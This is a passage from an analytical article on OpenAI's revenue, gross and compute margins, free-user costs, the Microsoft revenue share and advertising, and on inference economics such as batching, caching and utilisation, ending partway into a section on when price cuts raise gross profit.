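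| Period | Revenue | Adjusted gross margin | Gross margin in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | 40% | 28% |
| First quarter of 2025 | About $1.9 billion | Not reported | 33% |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | 33% (target: 46%) | 43% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | Not reported | 39% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
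| 2026, February forecast | $30 billion | About 52% | Not reported |

If the accounts showed 33% for the first quarter of 2025 and 43% for the whole year, the other three quarters must have averaged about 44%. The margin then fell by about five points at the start of 2026, but was still six points higher than a year earlier. 龙 takes the year-on-year rise as a sign that each unit of service is getting cheaper to deliver as OpenAI grows. That may be right over the year, but it doesn't describe the latest change. The quarterly figures are probably unaudited, so OpenAI may also have moved some costs between categories at the end of 2025.

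The first-quarter margin of 39% is well short of 52% on either measure. To average 52% over 2026, OpenAI would need about 55% in the remaining three quarters. The adjusted margin for the first quarter may have been lower still, since in 2025 it was ten points below the margin in the accounts.

No gross margin has come out for the second or third quarter. Reporters obtained only the adjusted operating margin, which also subtracts the costs of training, sales and administration. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, reported that it worsened in the second quarter. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, gives −150% for that quarter and −109% for the third. It is hard to infer the gross margin from these figures. OpenAI's costs totaled about $20.9 billion in the third quarter.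 Direct costs would be $6.1 billion of that at a gross margin of 39%, or $4.8 billion at 52%. That would leave $14.8 billion or $16.1 billion for other costs, and either is believable for a company that spends so heavily on training.

The gross margin may improve, because OpenAI no longer pays to run Sora and its engineers have made some of its services cheaper to run. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* says that in June 2026 they more than halved the cost of answering people who use ChatGPT without an account. The saving is tiny, because only a few hundred chips now serve those visitors. Even if serving them had previously taken a thousand chips at $5 an hour each, the bill would have been about $44 million a year, or 0.3% of the $14.1 billion forecast. The saving will matter only if the same methods work for the full product, which The Decoder calls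 an open question.

Buying computing capacity at short notice has become more expensive since 2025. In August 2026 the head of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said that prices for the newest chips were "setting new highs" and that even old ones were renting at prices last seen years ago (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's existing contracts probably protect it from some of this, but another surge in demand beyond its reserved capacity would cost more than the last one. To prepare for unforeseen demand, the company has planned almost $100 billion of backup capacity, according to Fortune's November 2025 report, but it would have to pay for those chips even when they sat idle.

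OpenAI has also been cutting its prices. Dina, citing Bloomberg, lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons revenue recovered in the third quarter. A price cut lowers the gross margin unless the cost of serving each token falls at least as fast. If the margin were 39% instead of 52% on the $30 billion of 2026 revenue that OpenAI forecast in February, direct costs would be about $3.9 billion higher, more than twice the 2025 overrun.

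## How can OpenAI have a 70% compute margin and a 33% gross margin?

The 70% compute margin includes only the cost of running models for paying users, while the 33% gross margin includes the cost of running them for everyone. Free users accounted for nearly half of OpenAI's inference bill in 2025, which explains most of the difference. The 70% figure is also for October 2025 alone, while the 33% figure is for the whole year.

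### From 70% to 33%

The Information reported the compute margin in December 2025, citing a person with knowledge of OpenAI's finances. The formula is:

compute margin = 1 − (inference for paying users ÷ revenue)

Paying users include subscribers, businesses and developers. The compute margin on them was roughly 35% in January 2024, about 52% at the end of that year and about 70% in October 2025. The cost of computing per $100 of revenue from these users therefore fell from about $65 to about $30 in 21 months. More efficient models, cheaper chips, higher prices or lighter use per customer could each have contributed. OpenAI has not confirmed the figures, and a spokesperson said only that the company had not released them (Bergen, 2025, *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*).

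A 33% gross margin means that direct costs are $67 of every $100 of revenue, while a 70% compute margin means that compute for paying users costs $30. A small part of the $37 difference arises because the gross margin covers all of 2025 and the compute margin is for October. Epoch AI cites a report that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025. That is 34% of revenue, so the compute margin for the full year was about 66%. The monthly figures give a similar estimate. If the margin rose steadily from 52% to 70% by October and then stayed there, the revenue-weighted average for the year would be about 65%.

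The remaining $3.9 billion of the $8.4 billion inference bill went on free users. The table shows how the costs add up.

| For every $100 of revenue | Cost |
|---|---|
| Inference for paying users, at the October 2025 rate | $30 |
| Additional inference for paying users, at the full-year rate | $4 |
| Inference for free users | $30 |
| Other direct costs | $3 |
| Total direct costs, 2025 | $67 |

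*An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note from the data company PitchBook, gives a lower estimate of $2.9 billion for the cost of inference for free users. That would put inference for paying users at $5.5 billion and the full-year compute margin at 58%, which is hard to reconcile with the monthly figures.

The same calculation suggests that the 40% adjusted gross margin OpenAI reported for 2024 left out most of the cost of free users. The compute margin probably averaged about 45% that year, so inference for paying users would have cost about $2.0 billion. At a 40% gross margin, all direct costs would have been only $2.2 billion. The remaining $0.2 billion looks far too small to cover free users, who already greatly outnumbered paying ones. If most of their cost was left out, the 40% margin for 2024 and the 33% margin for 2025 are not comparable. Without free users, the 2025 margin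 would have been about 63%.

### Which line of the accounts carries each cost?

The $7.5 billion cost of revenue in OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 is too small to include all of its inference costs. The missing part is most likely inference for free users, which OpenAI may count under sales and marketing. The Information reports that some AI startups classify part of their inference costs as marketing.

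There is some evidence that OpenAI does this too. Epoch AI noticed that one report put the company's 2024 marketing costs at $300 million, while another implied about $1 billion, and suggested that free users' inference might explain this kind of mismatch. The accounts that Zitron later published show marketing costs of $1.11 billion for 2024, close to the higher figure, and $5.73 billion for 2025. Subtracting $3.9 billion for free users from the 2025 figure would leave $1.8 billion for advertising, sales staff and other marketing, a believable amount.

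But the payments to Microsoft suggest that not all free inference is under marketing. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* calculates that Microsoft received 81% of the cost of revenue but only 9% of sales and marketing, or $527 million. If all $3.9 billion of free inference were under marketing, other suppliers would have had to provide at least $3.4 billion of it.

The accounts probably also include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, nominally 20%. Epoch AI says normal accounting rules would put this payment in cost of revenue. It left the payment out of its own margin estimate because it sees the arrangement as a way of dividing profits, not a cost of running models. OpenAI's adjusted margin seems to leave the payment out too, so it explains none of the $37.

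It is unclear how much Microsoft received. Documents seen by Where's Your Ed At, Zitron's newsletter, show that OpenAI paid Microsoft $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first nine months of 2025. Payments were 13% of OpenAI's audited revenue in 2024 and about 11% of its reported revenue in the first half of 2025, less than the full 20% share. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* explains that Microsoft also paid OpenAI a share of its own sales, so the documents may show only the difference. Microsoft's share for 2025 would therefore be about $1.4 billion at 11%, or $2.6 billion at 20%.

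If more of the audited cost of revenue went to Microsoft as its share, less of it could have been spent on inference for free users. The table assumes $4.5 billion of inference for paying users, $3.9 billion for free users and $0.4 billion of other direct costs.

| Microsoft's share included in cost of revenue | Free inference under other headings | Gross margin with all free inference counted | Gross margin with none counted |
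|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.3 billion | 33% | 63% |
| $1.4 billion | $2.7 billion | 22% | 52% |
| $2.6 billion | $3.9 billion | 13% | 43% |

The last row would explain the audited 43% most simply, because it would put all free inference under other headings. But it also conflicts most with the small amount of marketing money that went to Microsoft. In every row, revenue covers inference for all users, although little is left over at 13%.

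Payment fees, hosting and customer support are much smaller. They would normally be part of cost of revenue, and in the adjusted margin they have to fit within $0.4 billion. Epoch AI's estimate for servers, networking and similar technology, scaled to a full year, is about that much by itself. Epoch AI considers customer service staff a small cost compared with computing.

That leaves little room for app store commissions, which can be as high as 30% of a subscription. OpenAI may count as revenue only what it receives after the commission. Sacra says OpenAI does this for certain sales through Microsoft. If app stores kept $0.6 billion that OpenAI doesn't record, adding it to both revenue and costs would lower the audited margin only from 43% to 41%.

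OpenAI may also count some inference as research and development. According to documents seen by Where's Your Ed At, OpenAI spent $8.67 billion running inference on Microsoft's cloud in the first nine months of 2025. But the audited accounts show only $6.57 billion of Microsoft charges under cost of revenue and marketing combined for the whole year. If both sources are right, at least $2.1 billion of this inference must be under research and development.

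This could be legitimate, because researchers also run models to test them and to produce training data. But OpenAI may instead have classed part of the cost of serving users as research, which would make the true gross margin lower than any in the table. If fourth-quarter inference spending only matched the third quarter's, the total for the year would be $12.3 billion, or 94% of revenue. The published parts of the accounts don't show which explanation is right.

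### How the 2026 cap changes Microsoft's share

OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their revenue share in spring 2026. Rolfes reports that the rate remains 20%, but OpenAI's total payments through 2030 are capped at $38 billion. Without the cap, the payments could have reached $108 billion to $135 billion, so it saves OpenAI an estimated $70 billion to $97 billion. The higher estimate assumes that Microsoft would have received a full 20% of the roughly $680 billion in revenue that OpenAI forecast in February.

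Rolfes expects the payments to reach the cap around 2028, which is consistent with OpenAI's December forecasts. OpenAI forecast revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, so payments at 20% would total $28 billion by the end of 2027. The remaining $10 billion would be due on the next $50 billion of revenue.

OpenAI also gave up its 20% share of what Microsoft earns by selling OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to The Information's report on the new terms. The net saving is therefore smaller than the estimates for the cap alone.

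Once OpenAI reaches the cap, its gross margin in the accounts could rise by up to 20 percentage points without any change in the cost of running models. The compute margin and the adjusted gross margin would not change, since they already exclude the payment. The effect could appear earlier if OpenAI spreads the $38 billion over all its revenue through 2030, which would be about 6% of the revenue forecast in February. Rolfes uses a similar rate, 5%, for the first quarter of 2026, although that quarter ended before the contract changed. The terms after 2030 are not public, so the payments could resume.

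### What does a free user cost?

Rolfes puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 400 million in February 2025 and 920 million a year later. The table uses an average of 650 million for 2025, which is a reasonable guess. It also uses the 5% paying share reported for February 2026, on the assumption that the share was the same in 2025.

| Step | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|
| Average weekly users | 650 million |
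| Paying users, at 5% | 33 million |
| Free users | 617 million |
| Inference for free users | $3.9 billion |
| Cost per free user | $6.30 a year, or 53 cents a month |

With Rolfes' $2.9 billion estimate and the roughly 850 million free users of early 2026, the cost per weekly user falls to about $3.40 a year. If the average in 2025 was only 550 million weekly users, it rises to about $7.50. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a month costs less.

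OpenAI began showing advertisements in February 2026 to recover some of this cost. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Revenue Rises Via Compute Expansion* reports that the company planned to test them on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. Friar argues that people who are close to buying something will find relevant advertisements useful.

By August, advertising had reached a run rate of $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, according to Sacra.

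ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users at that time. If one in twelve paid, there were about 917 million free users, and advertising earned about $1.10 a year from each, roughly a sixth of the $6.30 each cost OpenAI in 2025. To cover the full cost, advertising would have to bring in about $5.8 billion a year, or 53 cents per free user per month. If OpenAI has halved the cost of a free user since 2025, advertising would have to bring in $2.9 billion a year, still almost three times the August run rate. Both amounts would be somewhat higher in practice, because selling advertisements also costs money.

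Rolfes reports that OpenAI's advertising business passed a run rate of $100 million about six weeks after launch, so it grew roughly tenfold in the next five months. But OpenAI had projected $2.5 billion of advertising revenue for 2026, and it had probably earned only about $0.2 billion by the end of August. To meet that projection, its monthly advertising revenue from September to December would have to average nearly seven times the August level.

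A shortage of advertisers may be holding revenue back. Sacra reports that OpenAI signed deals with two advertising companies, Magnite and PubMatic, to help fill unused ad space. OpenAI also blocks ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and doesn't show them to users it believes are under 18, so it has to earn more from the remaining conversations to make up for this.

OpenAI projects $100 billion of advertising revenue in 2030, according to Rolfes, and The Decoder reports a target of 2.75 billion weekly users that year. Meeting both targets would mean earning about $36 per weekly user. By Rolfes' figures, Meta took around 15 years to reach $100 billion of advertising revenue, and it then earned about $30 per monthly user.

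Free users also have value as future subscribers. Between February and December 2026, ChatGPT's paying subscribers rose from about 59 million to 100 million. If each free user still cost $6.30 a year, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on them over those ten months, or around $125 for each additional subscriber. A $20 monthly plan with a 70% compute margin leaves $14 after computing costs, so a subscriber would repay that in about nine months. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the free version brought in every additional subscriber and that they all pay $20, when many people pay less. Still, it shows why a company might reasonably treat free use as marketing.

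Advertising weakens the case for counting free users' inference as a marketing expense. When a free user sees an advertisement, the cost of answering that user becomes part of the cost of serving the advertiser. Moving free inference to cost of revenue would lower OpenAI's reported gross margin.

### Is running the models profitable?

Zitron had argued for years that OpenAI loses money on its customers. Obsolete quotes him as saying that the company's inference costs alone were "two or three times what they are making in revenue". The accounts he later published contradict this. OpenAI's total spending, including training and salaries, was 2.6 times its revenue in 2025, but its cost of revenue was only 0.57 times revenue.

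Obsolete concludes that the accounts definitively show OpenAI making far more from ChatGPT than it costs to serve, even with hundreds of millions of free users. The accounts support this for paying customers, assuming OpenAI hasn't classed part of the cost of serving them as research. They don't prove it once free users are included, because OpenAI may count the cost of their inference as marketing. The adjusted gross margin of 33% is better evidence, because it is positive and seems to include the cost of serving free users.

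Zitron also underestimated OpenAI's revenue. He assumed Microsoft's payments were exactly 20% of it and concluded that the company had earned far less than other reporters said. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* says the audited figures disprove this. The mistake doesn't discredit the inference costs in the same documents, but nobody has yet reconciled those costs with the accounts.

Critics have a stronger case when they point to OpenAI's total losses. After the first quarter of 2026, Where's Your Ed At calculated that the company would lose $36.6 billion that year if it reached $30 billion of revenue and its operating margin stayed the same. That projection looks about right, since OpenAI's adjusted operating losses were about $28 billion after three quarters. The $38.5 billion net loss for 2025 is weaker evidence because, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn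 last year ahead of planned IPO*, about $30 billion of it was a non-cash accounting charge that should not recur.

Much of the dispute comes from using one measure to support a claim about another.

| Measure | Value | The claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Compute margin | About 70% in October 2025 | Paying customers as a group bring in much more than their own inference costs |
| Adjusted gross margin | 33% in 2025 | Revenue covers inference for paying and free users together, before Microsoft's share |
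| Gross margin in the accounts | 43% in 2025 | Revenue exceeds the costs that OpenAI classes as cost of revenue |
| Operating result | Loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 | The company as a whole spends far more than it earns |

Rolfes mixes up these measures when estimating the cost of serving individual subscribers. The estimate divides OpenAI's total costs, including training, by the number of subscribers, which gives an "implied cost to serve" of $78 to $89 a month per paying user. Rolfes also says that only the $200 Pro plan and Enterprise plans cover their cost of delivery. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $35 a month per subscriber, including sales to developers. At a 70% compute margin, only about $10 of that would go on inference for paying users.

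Some subscribers on flat monthly fees can still cost far more than they pay. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that someone who uses just 25% of a plan's limit can produce a gross margin of −25% at best, which implies breaking even at about 20% of the limit. The estimate assumes that developers pay four times the cost of generating a token, which the blog considers implausible. A smaller markup would mean a larger loss.

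OpenAI can take such losses and still have a high average margin as long as most subscribers use little. Suppose ten people each pay $20 a month. Nine of them cost $3 each to serve and the tenth costs $33. OpenAI takes in $200 and spends $60, a compute margin of 70%, even though it loses $13 on the tenth subscriber. If two more people like the tenth join, the margin falls to 47.5%.

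## Why does the bill grow while each token gets cheaper?

OpenAI's inference bill quadrupled in 2025, even though the industry-wide price of a given quality of answer was falling by almost 40% a year. The bill is the number of tokens processed times the cost per token, so the number of tokens must have grown much faster than the cost per token fell. Some of that growth came from new users, but each user also seems to have needed several times as many tokens as before.

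### How a model answers a request

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which sit in memory attached to the chips. When a request arrives, the chips first process the whole prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips must read the weights from memory again, along with the KV cache, which holds stored results for all the earlier text.

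When a model serves a single user, reading its weights from memory takes far longer than the arithmetic. Each second, Nvidia's H100 chip can read about 3.3 trillion bytes and perform about a thousand trillion operations, according to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025). If eight of these chips share a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, reading all the weights takes 5.3 milliseconds, but the arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.02 milliseconds. The part of the chip that does arithmetic is therefore idle more than 99% of the time with one user.

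Providers therefore answer many requests together, which is called batching. One reading of the weights then produces a token for every user in the batch. In Erdil's simplest version, where reading and arithmetic happen at the same time, the slower of the two sets the pace:

time per token = the larger of (size of weights ÷ memory speed) and (2 × parameters × users ÷ arithmetic speed)

The table applies this to the 70-billion-parameter model, at Erdil's rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

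| Users served together | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 189 | $23.57 |
| 30 | 189 | $0.79 |
| 300 | 189 | $0.08 |
| 600 | 95 | $0.08 |

Up to about 300 users, each additional user adds almost no cost. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the model's weights from memory, so everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling.

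Real services cost more than the simple formula predicts because the chips also have to exchange data and read every user's KV cache. Erdil's fuller model gives $0.52 per million tokens for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model of this size, with 127 users on eight chips and 69 tokens per second for each user. Measured savings are also smaller than the formula predicts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) found that the marginal cost of serving falls as load rises, with diminishing returns. In those tests, according to *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, less than half the sixfold cut that perfect sharing would have achieved. The steepest savings come below about five requests, a range the earlier tests left out.

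The two phases also explain why providers charge more for output than for input. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, so Erdil estimates that input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens when prompts are short. Actual price differences are often larger. In July 2026, Anthropic charged five times as much for output as for input on its Opus model, and OpenAI charged six times as much on GPT-5.6 Sol (Rolfes 2026, *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*).

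### Trading speed for cost

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares a large batch to a city bus, which is slower but splits the cost among its passengers, and a small batch to a race car. Anthropic's "fast mode" offers the same model at about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. The paper explains that this requires only smaller batches and no special hardware.

Some customers will pay that much. Erdil found that providers' prices and speeds made sense if a token's value rose with roughly the cube of its speed. A token that arrives 2.5 times faster would then be worth about 16 times as much. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) argues that economists have neglected the value of speed by treating tokens as a uniform commodity. A developer that wants its chatbot to feel quick therefore won't run its chips at the cheapest setting.

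Developers can also cut costs by using only part of the model for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the weights are divided into blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. If each token uses one expert in 32, the arithmetic for that part of the model falls by a factor of 32. Memory reads fall by much less when the chips serve many users at once, because different users need different experts. If tokens are assigned to experts at random, as Erdil assumes, the chips read about 3% of the experts' weights for one user, 64% for a batch of 32 users, and 98% for a batch of 128.

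These models therefore need very large batches to be cheap, which favors companies with a lot of traffic. They also work best when many chips share one copy of the weights. In an example from Patel and colleagues, a group of 32 chips shares one copy of a DeepSeek model with about 670 billion parameters and reads it once, whereas five separate groups of eight chips would each read a full copy, or 3.35 trillion parameters in total. But the more chips share a model, the more data they must exchange for every token, and slow connections between them can cancel out the gain.

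If a new request starts with text the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, the provider can load the cached results and skip most of the prefill. This saves time and money, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text.

But the stored results take up memory, and the chips have to read them for every new token. Erdil calculates the cost of this reading for Mistral Large 2, which stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens of conversation, each new token requires reading 36 gigabytes, which costs at least $6.06 per million output tokens in most situations. Batching doesn't reduce this cost, since each user has a different conversation. DeepSeek-V3 stores only about 60 kilobytes per token, so the same conversation costs roughly a sixth as much to read.

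Another method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to predict the next few tokens and the large model to check them all in one pass. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of a 405-billion-parameter model at the same cost per token when four predictions in five are correct. Patel and colleagues tested a variant in which the large model makes the predictions itself, and in one setup it cut the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens. The method uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so it helps least when batches are already large.

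### From the price of a server to the cost of a token

All of these techniques raise the number of tokens that a server can produce in an hour. What each token costs then depends on how much of that capacity customers use:

cost per token = hourly price of the hardware ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

Suppose a server costs $24 an hour and can produce 10,000 tokens a second, or 36 million an hour.

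| Utilisation | Tokens produced per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 million | $0.67 |
| 75% | 27 million | $0.89 |
| 50% | 18 million | $1.33 |
| 25% | 9 million | $2.67 |

Halving utilisation doubles the cost of each token, because the server costs the same whether or not anyone is using it. No provider can run at 100% all day, since people send fewer requests at night and busy hours require spare capacity. The analyst's note *Anthropic* (Peterson, 2026), written before that company's stock market listing, assumes 60% utilisation.

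The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published enough data to test the formula. The Decoder reported that in one 24-hour period in early 2025, DeepSeek's models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from a cache, and 168 billion output tokens. Renting the chips for the day at $2 an hour each would have cost $87,072, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). That implies an average of 1,814 chips, or about 227 eight-chip servers.

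Independent engineers later rebuilt DeepSeek's system and measured its throughput. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second for each server of eight H100s, with separate servers for processing input and generating output. At $16 an hour per server, that is $0.085 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens at full load. The table applies those costs to DeepSeek's day of traffic, treating cached input as free.

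| Type of token | Number | DeepSeek-R1 price per million | Revenue at that price | Cost at full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 | About zero |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 | $23,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 | $33,000 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,000 | $56,000 |

DeepSeek's actual cost was $87,000, so the formula implies a utilisation of about 64%. That is plausible, though longer conversations or DeepSeek's different chips (H800s, a version of the H100) may explain part of the gap between the actual cost and the cost at full load. Without the cache, the cost at full load would have been about $85,000, so caching saved roughly a third.

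DeepSeek kept utilisation up by moving machines to research and training at night, according to its own description, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. A developer that trains its own models always has other work for idle chips, while a company that only serves models has to find customers for the quiet hours or absorb the cost. DeepSeek also sought customers for those hours by offering discounts at night.

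DeepSeek's theoretical gross margin was 85%. News reports gave its profit margin as 545%, which is profit divided by cost rather than by revenue. Both figures assume that every user paid the R1 price, but DeepSeek's app and website were free and its other main model was much cheaper. OpenAI also has users who pay nothing, though DeepSeek's figures show how profitable serving a model can be when everyone pays.

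By 2026 the same hardware could produce far more tokens. In April, NVIDIA published results for its GB300 chip running DeepSeek-R1 on MLPerf, an industry benchmark. In a test that requires quick responses, each chip produced 8,064 tokens per second, up from 2,907 six months earlier, because of software improvements alone. If the invented server above had eight of these chips, each would cost $3 an hour, and the cost at full load would have fallen from $0.29 to $0.10 per million tokens.

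Another benchmark gives similar results for a newer and larger model. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) measured a cost of $0.156 per million output tokens on the GB300, at 50 tokens per second per user. They also found that six weeks after the model's release, an older chip, the B200, produced about 1.7 times as many tokens for the same electricity as it had at release, again because of better software.

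These benchmarks assume a server that is always busy, so they understate what a commercial service pays. Patel and colleagues used their own benchmarks to estimate the margins of Crusoe, a cloud company that sells access to DeepSeek-R1. Crusoe charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens, and they estimated that these cost it at most $0.226 and $2.955. For a request with five times as much input as output, the margin would be about 66%. At 50% utilisation, the cost per token would double and the margin would fall to about a third.

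### Why the total keeps rising

A developer's inference bill has four factors:

bill = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × cost per token

Because the factors multiply, moderate growth in several of them can outweigh a large fall in the cost per token. The figures in this example are invented.

| Factor | Change over a year | Effect on the bill so far |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
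| Tasks per user | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Tokens per task | 3 times | 5.5 times |
| Cost per token | 0.4 times | 2.2 times |

OpenAI publishes only the number of users, which rose about 2.3-fold between February 2025 and February 2026. Its inference bill was four times as large in 2025 as in 2024. If the average number of users also rose 2.3-fold between those years and the cost per token halved, each user would have used about 3.5 times as many tokens. The true figure may be lower, because OpenAI's cost figure for 2024 seems to leave out most free users.

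OpenAI's forecasts assume that this growth will continue. The company expected its inference bill to rise about tenfold between 2025 and 2030, to $85 billion. To produce that bill, the number of tokens would have to grow about 31-fold if the cost per token fell by 20% a year, and more than a hundredfold if it fell by 39% a year.

#### Tokens per task

Reasoning models use more tokens per task, and the developer pays to generate their intermediate steps even when the user never sees them. Agents use far more. An agent is a program that uses a model repeatedly to complete a task, for example by reading files, changing code, running a test and deciding what to do next. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents use on average 3,500 times as many tokens as a model uses to answer a typical reasoning problem in a single response.

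Most of those tokens are input, because each call to the model includes the full record of the work so far. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and makes 50 calls. Each call writes 500 tokens, and that record grows by 2,000 tokens between calls. The table uses OpenAI's August 2026 prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were $4 per million input tokens, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output.

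| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price without caching | Price with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 5,000 | 500 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| 50 calls | 2.7 million | 25,000 | $11.30 | $1.95 |

Fifty calls use 540 times as much input as one call, because later calls read a much longer record. Doubling the number of calls would roughly quadruple the input. Caching cuts the price of the whole task by 83%, which is why it matters much more for agents than for short questions. With caching, the task still costs about 65 times as much as a single answer.

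The number of tokens is also hard to predict. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two runs of the same prompt differed by a factor of 30. In its own tests, which varied how precisely the user described a coding task, identical runs typically differed by a factor of only about 1.34, and the range of likely costs was easy to forecast. That is reassuring for developers that sell agents at a fixed monthly price. Their greater risk is probably customers who give agents far more work than expected.

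#### Users move to the newest model

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median published input price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. It also compares OpenAI's GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens in 2020, with Google's much more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 in 2025, a 600-fold drop.

But a median counts every model on the price list equally, including many small, cheap ones that few people use for difficult work. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) measured prices from January 2025 to July 2026 in several ways and got very different results.

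| What the index compares | Change in price per token |
|---|---|
| The same model over time | Down about 7% a year |
| Models of the same capability | Down about 39% a year |
| The average benchmarked model on sale | Up about 7% a year |

During this period, developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead released a better one at a similar price. Customers satisfied with last year's quality can save a lot by switching to a cheaper model, but those who always want the best pay about the same per token as before. All three figures describe list prices, so they are only indirect evidence about costs. Still, when a customer moves to a larger new model, the developer probably also loses much of what it saved on the old one.

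Many businesses have a good reason to choose a more expensive model over the one with the cheapest tokens, since fewer failures can make each completed task cost less. Rolfes compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at about 60 cents per attempt at an office task, with Meta's Muse Spark, at about 13 cents. If each failure costs $17 of an employee's time, and Opus succeeds 90% of the time while Muse Spark succeeds 75% of the time, a completed task costs $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark. The success rates are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If Muse Spark succeeded about 88% of the time, the two would cost the same.

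### OpenAI's efficiency gains and price cuts in 2026

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how its engineers more than halved the cost of serving ChatGPT visitors without an account in June 2026, but The Information lists possible methods, including caching, batching, sending easy questions to smaller models, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. Erdil estimates that quantizing a 70-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts its cost from $0.70 to $0.23 per million tokens, though lower precision can make answers slightly worse.

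If the new method worked equally well for all of ChatGPT and the API, it would halve the $14.1 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on inference in 2026. That would save about $7 billion over a full year, or 23 percentage points of gross margin on the $30 billion of revenue it forecast in February. This is an upper limit, because paying customers use many features that visitors without an account cannot. Other developers are making similar gains. The Decoder reported that in the same month DeepSeek published a method that speeds up inference by 60 to 85%. If a provider used all of that speedup to serve more people with the same chips, its cost per token would fall by 38 to 46%.

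OpenAI began cutting API prices a few weeks later. Chowdhury (2026), in *AI just got cheaper*, reported cuts of up to 80% on two smaller models, Luna and Terra, and linked them to growing competition. On 21 August OpenAI cut the price of its larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for three months, as VeitB (2026) announced on the company's developer forum in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*. The cut also applied to credits for Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026). Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna in September at half the price or less.

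The last column below prices the office task that Rolfes uses as a standard, with 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens.

| Model and date | Input, per million | Output, per million | Price of one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before the cut | $5.00 | $30.00 | 66 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 August | $4.00 | $20.00 | 48 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol, September | $2.00 | $10.00 | 24 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, before the cut | $2.50 | $15.00 | 33 cents |
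| GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30 July | $2.00 | $12.00 | 26 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before the cut | $1.00 | $6.00 | 13 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | $0.20 | $1.20 | 2.6 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna, September | $0.10 | $0.50 | 1.2 cents |

OpenAI attributes the September prices to improvements in inference and caching. Competition probably mattered too. In July Rolfes argued that OpenAI was dividing the market into cheap and premium models, not fighting a price war. Rolfes said the argument would fail if OpenAI or Anthropic cut the price of its flagship model by 15% or more before the end of August. OpenAI cut the price of Sol, which Rolfes counted as its premium model, by 20% on input and 33% on output.

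The cuts also cast doubt on Rolfes' estimate that a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to run. If that applied to Luna, OpenAI would now recover less than 10% of the cost of each token it sold. Luna is much more likely to be a small model that costs far less to run. The estimate looks high even for large models, since it is around 45 times the cost that Shan and colleagues measured for DeepSeek's largest model. However, OpenAI's models may be bigger, and its servers are not always full.

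### When a price cut raises gross profit

A price cut reduces what the developer earns on each token, so it raises gross profit only if sales grow enough to make up for this. The break-even point is:

required growth in sales = (old price − old cost) ÷ (new price − new cost)

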